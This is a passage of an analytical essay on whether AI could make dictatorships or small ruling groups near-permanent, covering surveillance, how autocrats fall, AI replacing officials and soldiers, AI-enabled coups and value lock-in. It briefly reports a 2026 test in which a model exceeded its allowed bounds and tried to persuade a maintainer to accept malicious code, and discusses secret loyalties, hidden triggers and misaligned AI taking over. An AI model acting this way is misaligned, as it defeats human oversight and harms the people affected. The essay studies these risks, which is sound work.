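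On this account, surveillance could help prevent an uprising in two ways. If the police arrest the first protester, nobody else joins, which is why Xu's ruler wants to find the radicals. If fear makes everyone wait for one more person to protest before joining, the protest also fails to spread. But police who only record who protests would see one person in the street in both societies until the second society erupted. To tell the two apart, they would need to know how each citizen would act in a situation that has not yet arisen, and many citizens don't know that themselves.

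Kuran's theory fits a quiet country and a collapsing regime equally well, so it is hard to test in advance. But it explains why a quiet country can be one small change away from revolt when outsiders can't tell.

### Syria, Bangladesh and Iran

The Assad family ruled Syria from 1970 to 2024 through four main intelligence agencies, which spied on one another as well as on the public. Research by Anita Gohdes, cited by Frantz and colleagues, found that during the civil war the government targeted its opponents more precisely where it could monitor the internet than where it could not. But the agencies could not arrest the rebel army that formed in the north-west, because the government did not control that area. The rebels began their offensive on 27 November 2024 and reached Damascus on 8 December. Poorly paid conscripts abandoned their posts. Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Hezbollah was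 recovering from a war with Israel, and neither saved Assad as they had before.

Bangladesh's government faced the other kind of threat, a mass movement in its own capital. In July 2024 it shut down the internet and its forces killed hundreds of people during student-led protests. The crowds kept growing, the army declined to keep firing on them, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled on 5 August.

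Iran ranks 12th of the 89 regimes for digital repression, but it faced protests in every year from 2000 to 2017, so surveillance had not deterred everyone from protesting. In November 2019 the government cut off the internet across the country during large protests. In 2022 the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police set off months of demonstrations, in which the security forces killed hundreds of people. The authorities later announced that cameras would identify women who went out without a headscarf, but many women continued to go out without one. The regime survived both waves of protest. Its forces obeyed orders to shoot and stayed loyal afterwards, which probably contributed more to its survival than the cameras did.

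### What rulers learn

Surveillance might still help a ruler who uses it to govern better. Frantz and colleagues report that Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online because the central government can use them to identify officials who are performing badly. A leadership that deals with such complaints early may face fewer crises, which would lower the exit rate even without arrests.

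Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue, by contrast, that machine learning could make an old problem of dictatorship worse (*Spirals of Delusion*, *Foreign Affairs*, 2022). Rulers punish bad news, so officials send good news and citizens keep their opinions to themselves. A system trained on this information will reproduce its distortions. Its conclusions then shape policy and censorship, which shape the next round of data, and the ruler may trust the results all the more because they come from a machine rather than from officials with careers to protect. Xu raises a related worry about surveillance generally, that in the long run arrests may teach people to hide their views even better.

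Farrell, Newman and Wallace had in mind the pattern-finding systems of the early 2020s. A system that understood why people lie to dictators might correct for the lies. Officials can falsify a harvest report, but it's much harder for them to also falsify satellite images of the fields, electricity use, bank payments and a million private conversations. A capable AI could compare these sources, detect inconsistencies in a province's figures, and estimate how far fear has distorted each source.

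Accurate information from AI would only help a ruler who wanted it. The Stasi's reports in 1989 were fairly accurate about the public mood, but the leaders disregarded them. A ruler could also order engineers to build a system that produces more welcome reports, or frighten them into building one without being asked. None of the studies above measures how well dictators understand their own countries, so the dispute rests on argument and a few cases. If the optimists about AI's accuracy are right, AI could help dictatorships last longer, because some have ended through mistakes their rulers made in ignorance.

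### Systems stronger than any yet tried

These studies cover older AI. The Golden Shield searched the internet for keywords, and the facial recognition that Chinese police bought before 2020 matched faces to records. Today's models can read and interpret a whole conversation. A government could in principle use them to read every message in the country, which the Stasi could not have done however many informers it had.

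Greater accuracy could change what surveillance can do. Suppose a country like East Germany, with 16.4 million people and 2,500 active dissidents, had a system that flagged 99% of the dissidents. The system's usefulness would depend on how often it wrongly flagged anyone else.

| Share of other citizens wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are dissidents |
|---|---|---|
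| 1% | 164,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 16,400 | 13% |
| 0.01% | 1,640 | 60% |
| 0.001% | 164 | 94% |

If a surveillance system wrongly flags many people as opponents, arresting everyone on its list would be mass repression of the kind that tends to provoke an uprising. A sufficiently accurate system would let the police remove nearly the whole opposition and hardly touch anyone else. The shift from one to the other could be abrupt, and studies of earlier technology would have given little warning of it. Modest past effects are therefore weak evidence that future effects will be modest.

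The measured effects of surveillance are not evidence of near-permanence, because none comes close to the 58-fold cut in the exit rate that a thousand-year half-life requires. China is the closest thing to a large-scale test of AI surveillance, but it is a single regime. Even if we count it as fully policed by AI since 2013, thirteen years without a collapse would be consistent with an exit rate as high as 20% a year. China's government was also stable before it bought the technology.

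The historical cases suggest which ways of ending a dictatorship better surveillance would block first. A system that could spot organisers early and gauge the public mood might have kept the Leipzig demonstrations small. It would have been less useful against the rebels who marched on Damascus, or against Moscow's decision to abandon its allies. Once 70,000 people were in the street, the East German leadership had all the information it needed, but it could not be sure that any force would attack them.

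## Whether AI could free a ruler from depending on other people

Like the East German leaders in Leipzig, every ruler depends on other people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, stall, leak the orders or change sides. The first premise of the argument for permanence is that AI could do these people's work and would not refuse. How much longer a regime would then last depends on how often refusal has brought rulers down and how much of the work AI can take over.

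### How autocrats have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish what happened to 303 of them. The table shows how many lost power by each route and who usually has to stop cooperating for that route to work.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share | Who stops cooperating |
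|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% | Ministers, generals, party leaders or guards |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Citizens, and usually the troops sent against them |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% | Citizens, and allies who won't fight on |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | As few as one person with access to the ruler |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Nobody inside the country |

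Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so the coup row also covers defections by civilian allies. The count leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by ruling bodies and hereditary successions. Elections are an important omission. They ended 19 of the 44 dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, while protests ended 10, according to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright in *The Digital Dictators* (2020). A ruler loses an election only if officials count the votes more or less honestly and the security forces accept the result. A ruler can die in office without anyone refusing orders, but the succession gives the ruler's allies a chance to back somebody else.

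Since the Cold War, revolts have accounted for a larger share of autocrats' falls from power, and coups have become rarer. According to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, revolts removed 4% of the autocrats who lost office before the Cold War ended, 12% of those who lost office afterwards, and a quarter of those who lost office between 2010 and 2012. To explain the decline in coups, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, point to the changed priorities of Western powers and to the decline of military governments, which made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% when they wrote.

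Even uprisings usually succeed because armed men refuse orders. When riots broke out in Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest, and the crowd turned on him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets. Protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force, and within three days he was under arrest. An army of machines that kept firing might have saved him despite the public's hatred.

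Regimes often survive the fall of their rulers. Geddes and colleagues distinguish cases in which voters choose the next leaders, cases in which someone from the same ruling group takes over, and cases in which a rival group sets up a new autocracy. They found that treating every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50%. The Soviet system, for example, lasted another 27 years after Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. This is why insiders could remove two-thirds of the leaders in the table while coups ended only about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000. Replacing the palace guard with machines would therefore do more to keep an individual dictator in power than to make dictatorships last longer.

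Some rulers have escaped the control of their ruling coalitions without AI. In Svolik's account, the only effective check on a dictator who wants more power is the threat that his allies will replace him. Because the allies can't be sure a rebellion would succeed, they may let a small power grab pass. A ruler who gets away with several can become too powerful for them to remove, as Stalin, Fidel Castro, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi did. These four cases are about the closest historical test of the premise. None of the four fell to his inner circle, and each ruled for more than two decades. But a stroke killed Stalin, Castro retired after half a century, a foreign army removed Saddam and an uprising removed Qaddafi.

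The shares in the table also allow a rough calculation of how much difference the premise could make by itself. Suppose a dictatorship has the 4% yearly exit rate from the earlier examples, split among the five routes in the table's proportions, and AI completely closes some of those routes.

| Routes that AI closes | Remaining exit rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 17 years |
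| Removal by insiders | 1.3% | 54 years |
| Also uprisings and public pressure | 0.48% | 146 years |
| Also assassination | 0.21% | 328 years |

A half-life of a thousand years requires an exit rate of 0.07%, and perfect control at home would still leave the rate at three times that. These figures are imprecise because the shares describe leaders rather than regimes and leave out elections and deaths. Foreign intervention might also become rarer if AI made the country harder to attack. Still, a rise in the half-life from 17 years to 328 would make an enormous difference to the people living under the regime, and it would give the ruler a long time to work on reducing the remaining risk.

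### Which jobs AI would have to take over

Advisers and propagandists are the easiest to replace, because they work mostly with words. AI in late 2026 can summarise intelligence, draft a strategy and present the news. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its anchors don't exist, that they need no salary, and that the police will never search their homes. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, adds that they won't protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. To replace the inner circle, AI would have to judge which rivals are dangerous and give the ruler unwelcome news. If it could, fewer people would have the secrets and access that a palace coup requires.

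Rulers also depend on officials to carry out their orders. Current AI models can read a case file, apply written rules and draft a decision, and some governments plan to use them widely. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates' prime minister said that, two years from then, AI agents acting on their own would be doing half of the federal government's work. A year earlier, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". Neither statement shows that AI can do the work, and running a tax office for years, with its exceptions and appeals, is much harder than drafting letters. If AI did this work instead, officials could no longer slow down orders they disliked, and a ruler who wanted to falsify an election would not need thousands of people to go along with it.

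Gunitsky, whose post summarises an article written with the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that AI could also spare rulers from choosing between competence and loyalty. Capable subordinates are the most dangerous, since the general who wins wars is also best placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore often preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates, and governed badly as a result. A capable AI that obeyed would remove this trade-off and prevent some of the blunders that have ended dictatorships.

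Workers and taxpayers have leverage over a ruler because they can withhold their labour and taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described labour as something valuable that nobody can seize. A government can lock people up, but that doesn't give it their skilled work. AI already does much of the programming at the companies that build it. To make a general strike harmless, it would also have to run ports, farms, mines and power stations, most of which still need many workers. If it could, rulers would no longer face the economic pressure from below that often accompanies uprisings and negotiated transitions.

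Soldiers and police are the hardest to replace and the most important. AI can steer drones, help officers choose targets and search camera footage for a face. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but people build, supply and launch them, and still fly most of them. No police force has machines that can search a block of flats, hold a street against a crowd and take prisoners without human officers. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance can find an opponent, but somebody still has to make the arrest, and the people sent to do it can shirk, defect or disobey. If machines did the whole job, soldiers could not turn on a ruler as they did on Ceauşescu, and most military coups would be impossible too.

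The share of an army that a ruler must automate before the remaining soldiers stop being a threat could be well below 100%, though nobody has measured it. Mutinies spread much as protests do in Kuran's account, because each unit that refuses an order makes refusal safer for the next. A few thousand machines that were certain to obey could stop a mutiny from spreading, since the first officers to mutiny would know they faced a fight.

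Officers and officials may foresee being replaced, and they have most of their leverage before the systems that would replace them work. In China, a system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to switch it off in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. But automation can also advance in small steps that each look like an ordinary efficiency measure. According to Svolik, allies fail to act in time in this kind of situation.

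### Taking power with AI

Replacing people with AI could help someone take power as well as keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three conditions that would raise the risk. AI systems in the army or the civil service might be loyal to the person at the top instead of to the law. They might have secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to much more capable systems than everyone else has. Any of these would let a small group do what once required the consent of many. All three depend on how institutions buy, train and supervise AI, so institutions can act on them in advance.

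Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours the example of a head of state who has government AI systems trained to be personally loyal, then cancels the next election. The civil servants and judges' staff who might have objected are no longer there. Hadshar expects softer methods to matter at least as much as robot armies. AI companies and governments with very large AI workforces could buy off opponents with deals, turn the public against their rivals, and move too fast for outsiders to follow. Elections might continue while a few people made the important decisions. Hadshar would not worry much about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview.

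*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the threat and has the means to stop it.

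nonplus reached the 23% by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Breaking a judgement into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no data. The 23% also depends on both assumptions holding. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of that would get about 14% from these scenarios, plus whatever risk remains if either assumption fails.

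The chance that a small group takes power is also different from the chance that it keeps it. If a group took power with 23% probability and then faced the 4% annual exit rate of an ordinary dictatorship, the chance that it would still be in power a century later would be about 0.4%. At an annual exit rate of 0.07%, it would be 21%. "Controlling the future" does suggest lasting control, so the 23% may already include some judgement about permanence, and multiplying it by a survival rate would then count that judgement twice. In either case, the figure isn't evidence that such control would last.

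### When nobody plans it

People could also lose their leverage without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people, so a government that let its population starve or flee would lose its workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on its people.

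In their account, the process starts with ordinary competition. A firm that lets AI make its decisions outperforms one that insists on human approval, so investors move their money to the first. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which makes people even less competitive. Wages shrink as a share of income, so consumers have less to spend and firms have less reason to cater to them. The companies that profit use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and get rules that let them automate further. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented.

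Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe way people could lose influence. In the mild one, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through welfare payments or shares, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

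This outcome need not be a concentration of power as defined at the outset. Authority might pass to AI systems that no person controls, or stay spread over thousands of firms, none of which could change course alone. That would in some ways be harder to reverse than a dictatorship, because there would be no ruler to die, quarrel with allies or have a change of heart. But nobody would be jailing people who tried to organise against it, and in the early stages citizens would still have courts, money and votes. The process could also make it easier for an ordinary dictator to take power later, because strikes and mutinies would already have lost their force.

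Governments don't always neglect people whose work they don't need. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in public budgets, because the old vote and the young expect to grow old. So voting gives people some power even when their work isn't needed. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live under institutions that everyone else's leverage keeps working, and that a wholly retired population would be in a different position. No existing country shows which view is right. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If war, regulation or a chip shortage halted progress for twenty years, voters could rewrite the rules while employers and armies still needed them.

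### Oil money as a precedent

States that get most of their income from oil come closest today to being able to do without their people's work. Their governments don't have to bargain with taxpayers. Kuwait and Qatar tax their citizens lightly, pay them generously, and leave much of the work to foreigners whom they can deport. If AI profits had the same effect, many more governments might resemble theirs.

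Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were more autocratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Ross argued that oil governments buy off discontent with low taxes and high spending, and also spend more on repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) challenged this. It followed countries over long periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and found that they did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Comparing countries with each other could mislead because many oil producers, especially in the Gulf, were autocratic before they found oil.

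Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that both results can be right for their periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profits. Oil began to hinder transitions to democracy after governments nationalised their oil industries. This matters for the AI comparison because most countries have no leading AI company to tax. Their governments would be like those of oil states in 1950, with the profits going abroad and one or two foreign governments collecting them.

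*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), a later study by Joseph Wright, Frantz and Geddes, examined how oil income affects the different ways a dictatorship can end. Comparisons of each country with itself over time showed that more oil income made it less likely that a rival autocratic group would seize power, but had no clear effect on the chance of democratization. Dictatorships with more oil income also spent more on their armed forces, which may have kept the officers content. On this evidence, oil protects a regime by paying its henchmen rather than by making citizens irrelevant. If AI replaced the henchmen, the ruler would no longer depend on them, as rulers with oil still do.

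Oil has not made any regime safe from its people. The shah of Iran had one of the world's largest oil incomes and fell in 1979, after strikes by oil workers had stopped exports. Qaddafi also had oil and was overthrown. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a country's institutions before the windfall matter a great deal. If the same is true of AI, countries that agree on how to tax it and share its profits before the money arrives should be much safer than those that try afterwards. But AI differs from oil in one important way. An oil state still needs oil workers, who can strike as Iran's did, while a fully automated economy would not need workers at all.

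### People who could still refuse

Gunitsky argues that a dictator who automates the state becomes dependent on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain its systems. He calls them digital praetorians, after the guards who came to choose Rome's emperors. Their work is too technical for the ruler to check, so they could delay an alert by a few hours, or make a recognition system fail on the day a challenger marched on the capital. The Kremlin already treats such people carefully. When IT specialists fled after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

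A small group can keep the exit rate high even if each member is very loyal. Suppose each of ten engineers has a 0.2% chance per year of successfully disabling the system alone. The total is 2% a year, which gives a half-life of 35 years. To lower the total to 0.07%, each engineer's chance would have to fall to 0.007% a year, or one betrayal in about 14,000 years of service. But a ruler can divide access so that no one can disable the system alone, and ten people are much easier to pay and watch than ten thousand. The objection would also be much weaker if AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky doubts that this will happen in the foreseeable future, but reports that a prominent AI researcher expects it soon.

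Most autocracies would also depend on foreigners, since they can't build the best systems themselves. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the giant data centre that the Emirates' plans rely on. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for every customer until Washington lifted the order on 30 June. A government whose police and tax offices ran on those models would have suddenly lost access to them. But rulers have sometimes preferred foreign guards, because foreigners have no local faction to join. Gunitsky cites the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard as an example.

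AI might also prove unreliable, or refuse orders. Surveillance that flags too many innocent people provokes a backlash. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, adds that a stricter threshold misses real threats, so rulers swing between flagging too many people and too few, as China's rulers have. More accurate systems would ease this dilemma, and human informers make both kinds of mistake too, so unreliability looks like a serious problem for rulers today but a doubtful barrier in the long run.

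Whether military AI would refuse a ruler's orders depends on who controls its training. A developer could train it to obey the constitution and reject an order to fire on protesters, and such an army might be safer than a human one. But a ruler who controls the developer, or who can retrain a model that anyone may download, could train the refusal away. Whether that change would last depends on how stable AI values are. In a human army, a revolution can begin when a few units mutiny while others obey. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so it is more likely that all of them would refuse or none would, which makes the choice of what to train them to do unusually consequential.

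The ruler won't be the only one with AI. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Rival institutions can automate too. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another in capability (Cotra, 2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*), so a ministry, a parliament and an opposition party could all have similar tools. Having AI in many hands is probably the best protection available at present, but it could fail in two ways. Cotra fears that AI which speeds up AI research could open a much wider gap between companies. Citizens also mostly use models that run in someone else's data centre, so a government may be able to cut off their access.

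Finally, robots lag behind software. A model can be copied in minutes, but a robot that patrols a street has to be built, fuelled and repaired. This gap may close quickly once AI designs the robots and runs the factories. Until the gap closes, a ruler could dispense with advisers and many officials but would still need electricians, lorry drivers and riot police. The ruling coalition would be smaller, and armed men would make up more of it. The regime would resemble a military government, the kind of autocracy that has tended to end soonest.

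## Whether AI could hold values fixed

The second premise of the argument for permanence is that AI could stop value drift, the gradual change in what a person, institution or AI system aims at. This premise matters because even machines that never disobeyed would keep a regime in place only while whoever commanded them kept wanting the same thing. Such aims have rarely lasted, because leaders die and opinions change.

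Stopping drift would not by itself make an ordinary dictatorship last much longer. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Presumably most lose power for other reasons first. Drift becomes important once a ruler has dealt with coups, uprisings and foreign enemies, because it is then one of the few things left that could end the regime.

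### From storing values to keeping them

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a digital mind could preserve values more fully than writing can. Writing preserves only what the writer thought to include, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they had never heard of. A digital mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, meaning a working software copy of a particular person's brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing borderline cases with an institution's founders and kept a large record of their views.

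Computers occasionally make errors in stored data, but comparing copies can correct almost all of them. Suppose that each stored bit has an independent 1% chance per year of flipping, which is far worse than real hardware. An institution keeps three copies, compares them once a year and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. The correction fails for a given bit only if at least two of its copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the probability of failure falls to about 0.001%.

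| Number of copies | Chance per year that the majority is wrong about a given bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million |
| 27 | 1 in 6 × 10²⁰ |

With 27 copies, a memory of a trillion bits would have a 99.8% chance of lasting a million years without an uncorrected error. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. The institution can also protect a calculation from errors by splitting it into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that a calculation of w operations then requires a total number of operations proportional to w log w, which is feasible even for very large calculations.

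This assumes that errors strike each copy independently. A meteorite that hits a data centre damages every bit in it at once, so the copies have to be far apart. If they are, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. The deliberate act seems the more serious danger. Any government needs some way to update its software, if only to fix security flaws, and a person who controls the updates can change every copy at once, after which error correction would preserve the new version.

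The next step is to build AI systems that pursue the stored aims. Finnveden and colleagues consider this easier than the general alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban rival AI, so its own systems would not need to be competitive. It could therefore use slow and expensive methods, such as having many AI systems study every part of another system's workings. An institution still competing with rivals would not have this advantage and would have to rely on whatever methods were quick enough.

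Even a well-aligned system might drift, because it has to keep learning to act in a changing world. In people, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs about facts. If the same is true of AI, learning new facts could shift its aims. Error correction can't prevent this, since the computer has made no error. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to an original, well-tested copy. For jobs that require long experience, such as research, copies that have learned less could check the work of those that have learned more. For important decisions, the institution could start many fresh copies, give each a different summary of the situation, and have them discuss it and vote.

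Finnveden and colleagues regard the case for preserving information as solid but are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a society that accepted complete stagnation could achieve it. These are claims about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to try, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could never change.

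### Copying a rule and applying it

A rule's effect can change even when its wording is perfectly preserved. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden unreasonable searches in the same words since 1791. It was written before telephones existed, so its text could not settle whether police needed a warrant to tap them. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that no warrant was needed, because the police had not entered anyone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court abandoned that reasoning.

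Suppose that the United States had stored the minds of its constitution's drafters as well as their words. Somebody would have to explain telephones to a fresh copy of a drafter, who might allow a wiretap if it was compared to listening at an open window but not if it was compared to opening a sealed letter. Briefing several copies in different ways would reveal whether their answers depended on the explanation, which a written constitution cannot do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and keep similar questions away from its systems in future. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether to prevent new cases like the telephone from arising.

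Majority voting is less reliable for judgements than for bits because copies of one mind share the same blind spots. If each of 27 copies had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong only about once in 18 million cases. But if one new dilemma in a hundred misled all the copies in the same way, the vote would be wrong just as often, however many copies took part. An institution that faced one new dilemma a year, and could not survive a wrong answer, would have a half-life of 69 years.

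Most wrong answers, however, would not harm a dictatorship. A regime that exists to keep one family in power could get its wiretapping law wrong for centuries without losing power. Wrong answers are dangerous when they concern who rules. If the Leader has a software copy made of his brain and the two later disagree, the rule "Obey the Leader" doesn't settle which of them his machines should obey. One central interpreter could prevent the machines from splitting into hostile camps, but it would create a single point of failure. Finnveden and colleagues would address this by having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone acts.

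Resetting has a drawback too, because it restores any flaw in the original. A system might behave perfectly until it receives a signal that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system closely whenever such a signal appears, and using tools that let other systems read its reasoning. If an engineer had given the first version a secret loyalty and those tools failed to detect it, every reset would bring it back.

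### Objections to the premise

Hanson argues that human values have always drifted, mainly through competition and changing circumstances rather than careful reasoning, and he sees no reason to single out AI as a cause of drift. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he describes lock-in as a time when the values that control actions stop changing. The part about actions is important because a government might store its founding values perfectly but act against them under pressure. For example, if its founders had banned autonomous weapons and its neighbour had not, it might have to break the ban or lose a war.

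Finnveden and colleagues have two replies. The first is that if one coalition is already dominant, no new technology is likely to favour its powerless rivals enough for them to overtake it. The second is that if AI systems can pursue any ultimate goal with equal skill, competition will mostly stop favouring some goals over others. The second reply works for goals that concern only the distant future, but not for values that forbid useful things now, like the ban on autonomous weapons. The first is stronger, but it assumes that one coalition is already dominant.

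Karnofsky accepts that lock-in is a serious possibility, but he named it as one of the two weakest points in his series of essays on why this century may be the most important. He lists the causes of change that technology might remove: ageing and death, the turnover of generations, the limits on what a government can monitor, natural events, and the wish to improve things, which may fade when little is left to improve. As an extreme case, he imagines a virtual world that resets itself whenever some key feature changes. He considers attack from outside the cause of change most likely to remain. He calls this part of his series underdeveloped and says he is far from confident in it. He objects mainly that the evidence is thin, and the evidence has not changed much since he wrote.

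Rulers may also change their minds. If they keep the right to amend the AI's stored values, they leave in place one of the ways change could happen that the system was meant to prevent. Giving up that right would bind them to their earlier judgement, because the AI would treat any later change of heart as drift to be corrected. People who have spent their lives gaining power seem unlikely to cede it to an AI with fixed values, even if those values are their own. They might do so near death, when the alternative is an heir they distrust. A group of rulers who distrust one another has a better reason, because an AI that enforces their bargain could stop any one of them from breaking it.

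Moral reflection could also undermine the premise. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually find, institutions with very different values might come to agree. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim would then be false for institutions that keep thinking about philosophy, but it would still hold for those that refuse to. Convergence therefore offers the least protection against the rulers who most need to change, because a dictator who feared being persuaded could ban the inquiry.

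The most obvious objection is that nobody has solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues agree, but reply that failure would probably not restore ordinary politics. If people keep building more numerous and more capable AI systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world, and the dictator's loss of power would not return it to the public. This reply is persuasive about the most capable systems, but it leaves out the possibility that AI is reliable enough for a ruler to depend on for twenty years and then fails in some limited way, as other complex systems do, while people can still take advantage of the failure.

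Recent evidence suggests that developers have real but incomplete control over their models. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading models argued for conspiracy theories when told to, while GPT-5.2 almost always refused. So a model can refuse firmly even when instructed to comply. But *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond what the testers had allowed in order to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

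One incident doesn't show how often models do this. But for a concentration of power to have a half-life of a thousand years, its chance of ending in any given year, from fatal AI failures and all other causes combined, could be no higher than 0.07%. Tests that last days or weeks can't establish that level of reliability for systems that must keep learning for decades.

### Whether a population's beliefs could be fixed

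A ruler whose machines did all the work could largely ignore public opinion. Until machines can do that, a population that believed in the regime would be almost as useful to the ruler as an obedient army. Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that language models learn people's opinions, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced.

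In one mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and consults the AI, which pools everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the echoed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

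With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, that factor is 0.64, so the echoes fade and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, so the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady pace. The group becomes ever more certain of a value that depends mostly on its earliest measurements, and later measurements cannot move the group away from it.

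This is a true absorbing state, but the theorem shows only that the group will never settle on exactly the right value. The group could still settle very close to it, because the early measurements of a hundred people contain a lot of information. The people in the model also never notice that the AI is echoing them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, would work against lock-in.

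People seem more likely to notice that an AI is unreliable on subjects where they get feedback. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI assistant argued for a wrong answer at the end. Among people who had talked with it and had received feedback on earlier questions, 67% agreed with it if it had been helpful before, but only 21% if it had been unhelpful. Without feedback, its record made no difference. In politics, people get feedback on some questions, such as whether prices have risen, but almost none on whether a government deserves to rule, so their trust in an AI's answer to that question could last indefinitely.

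Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people. On each of four topics from an online debating forum, the simulated people consulted an authority that could see their opinions. They converged on one of the two extremes every time. But they were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside, so their agreement is not very surprising.

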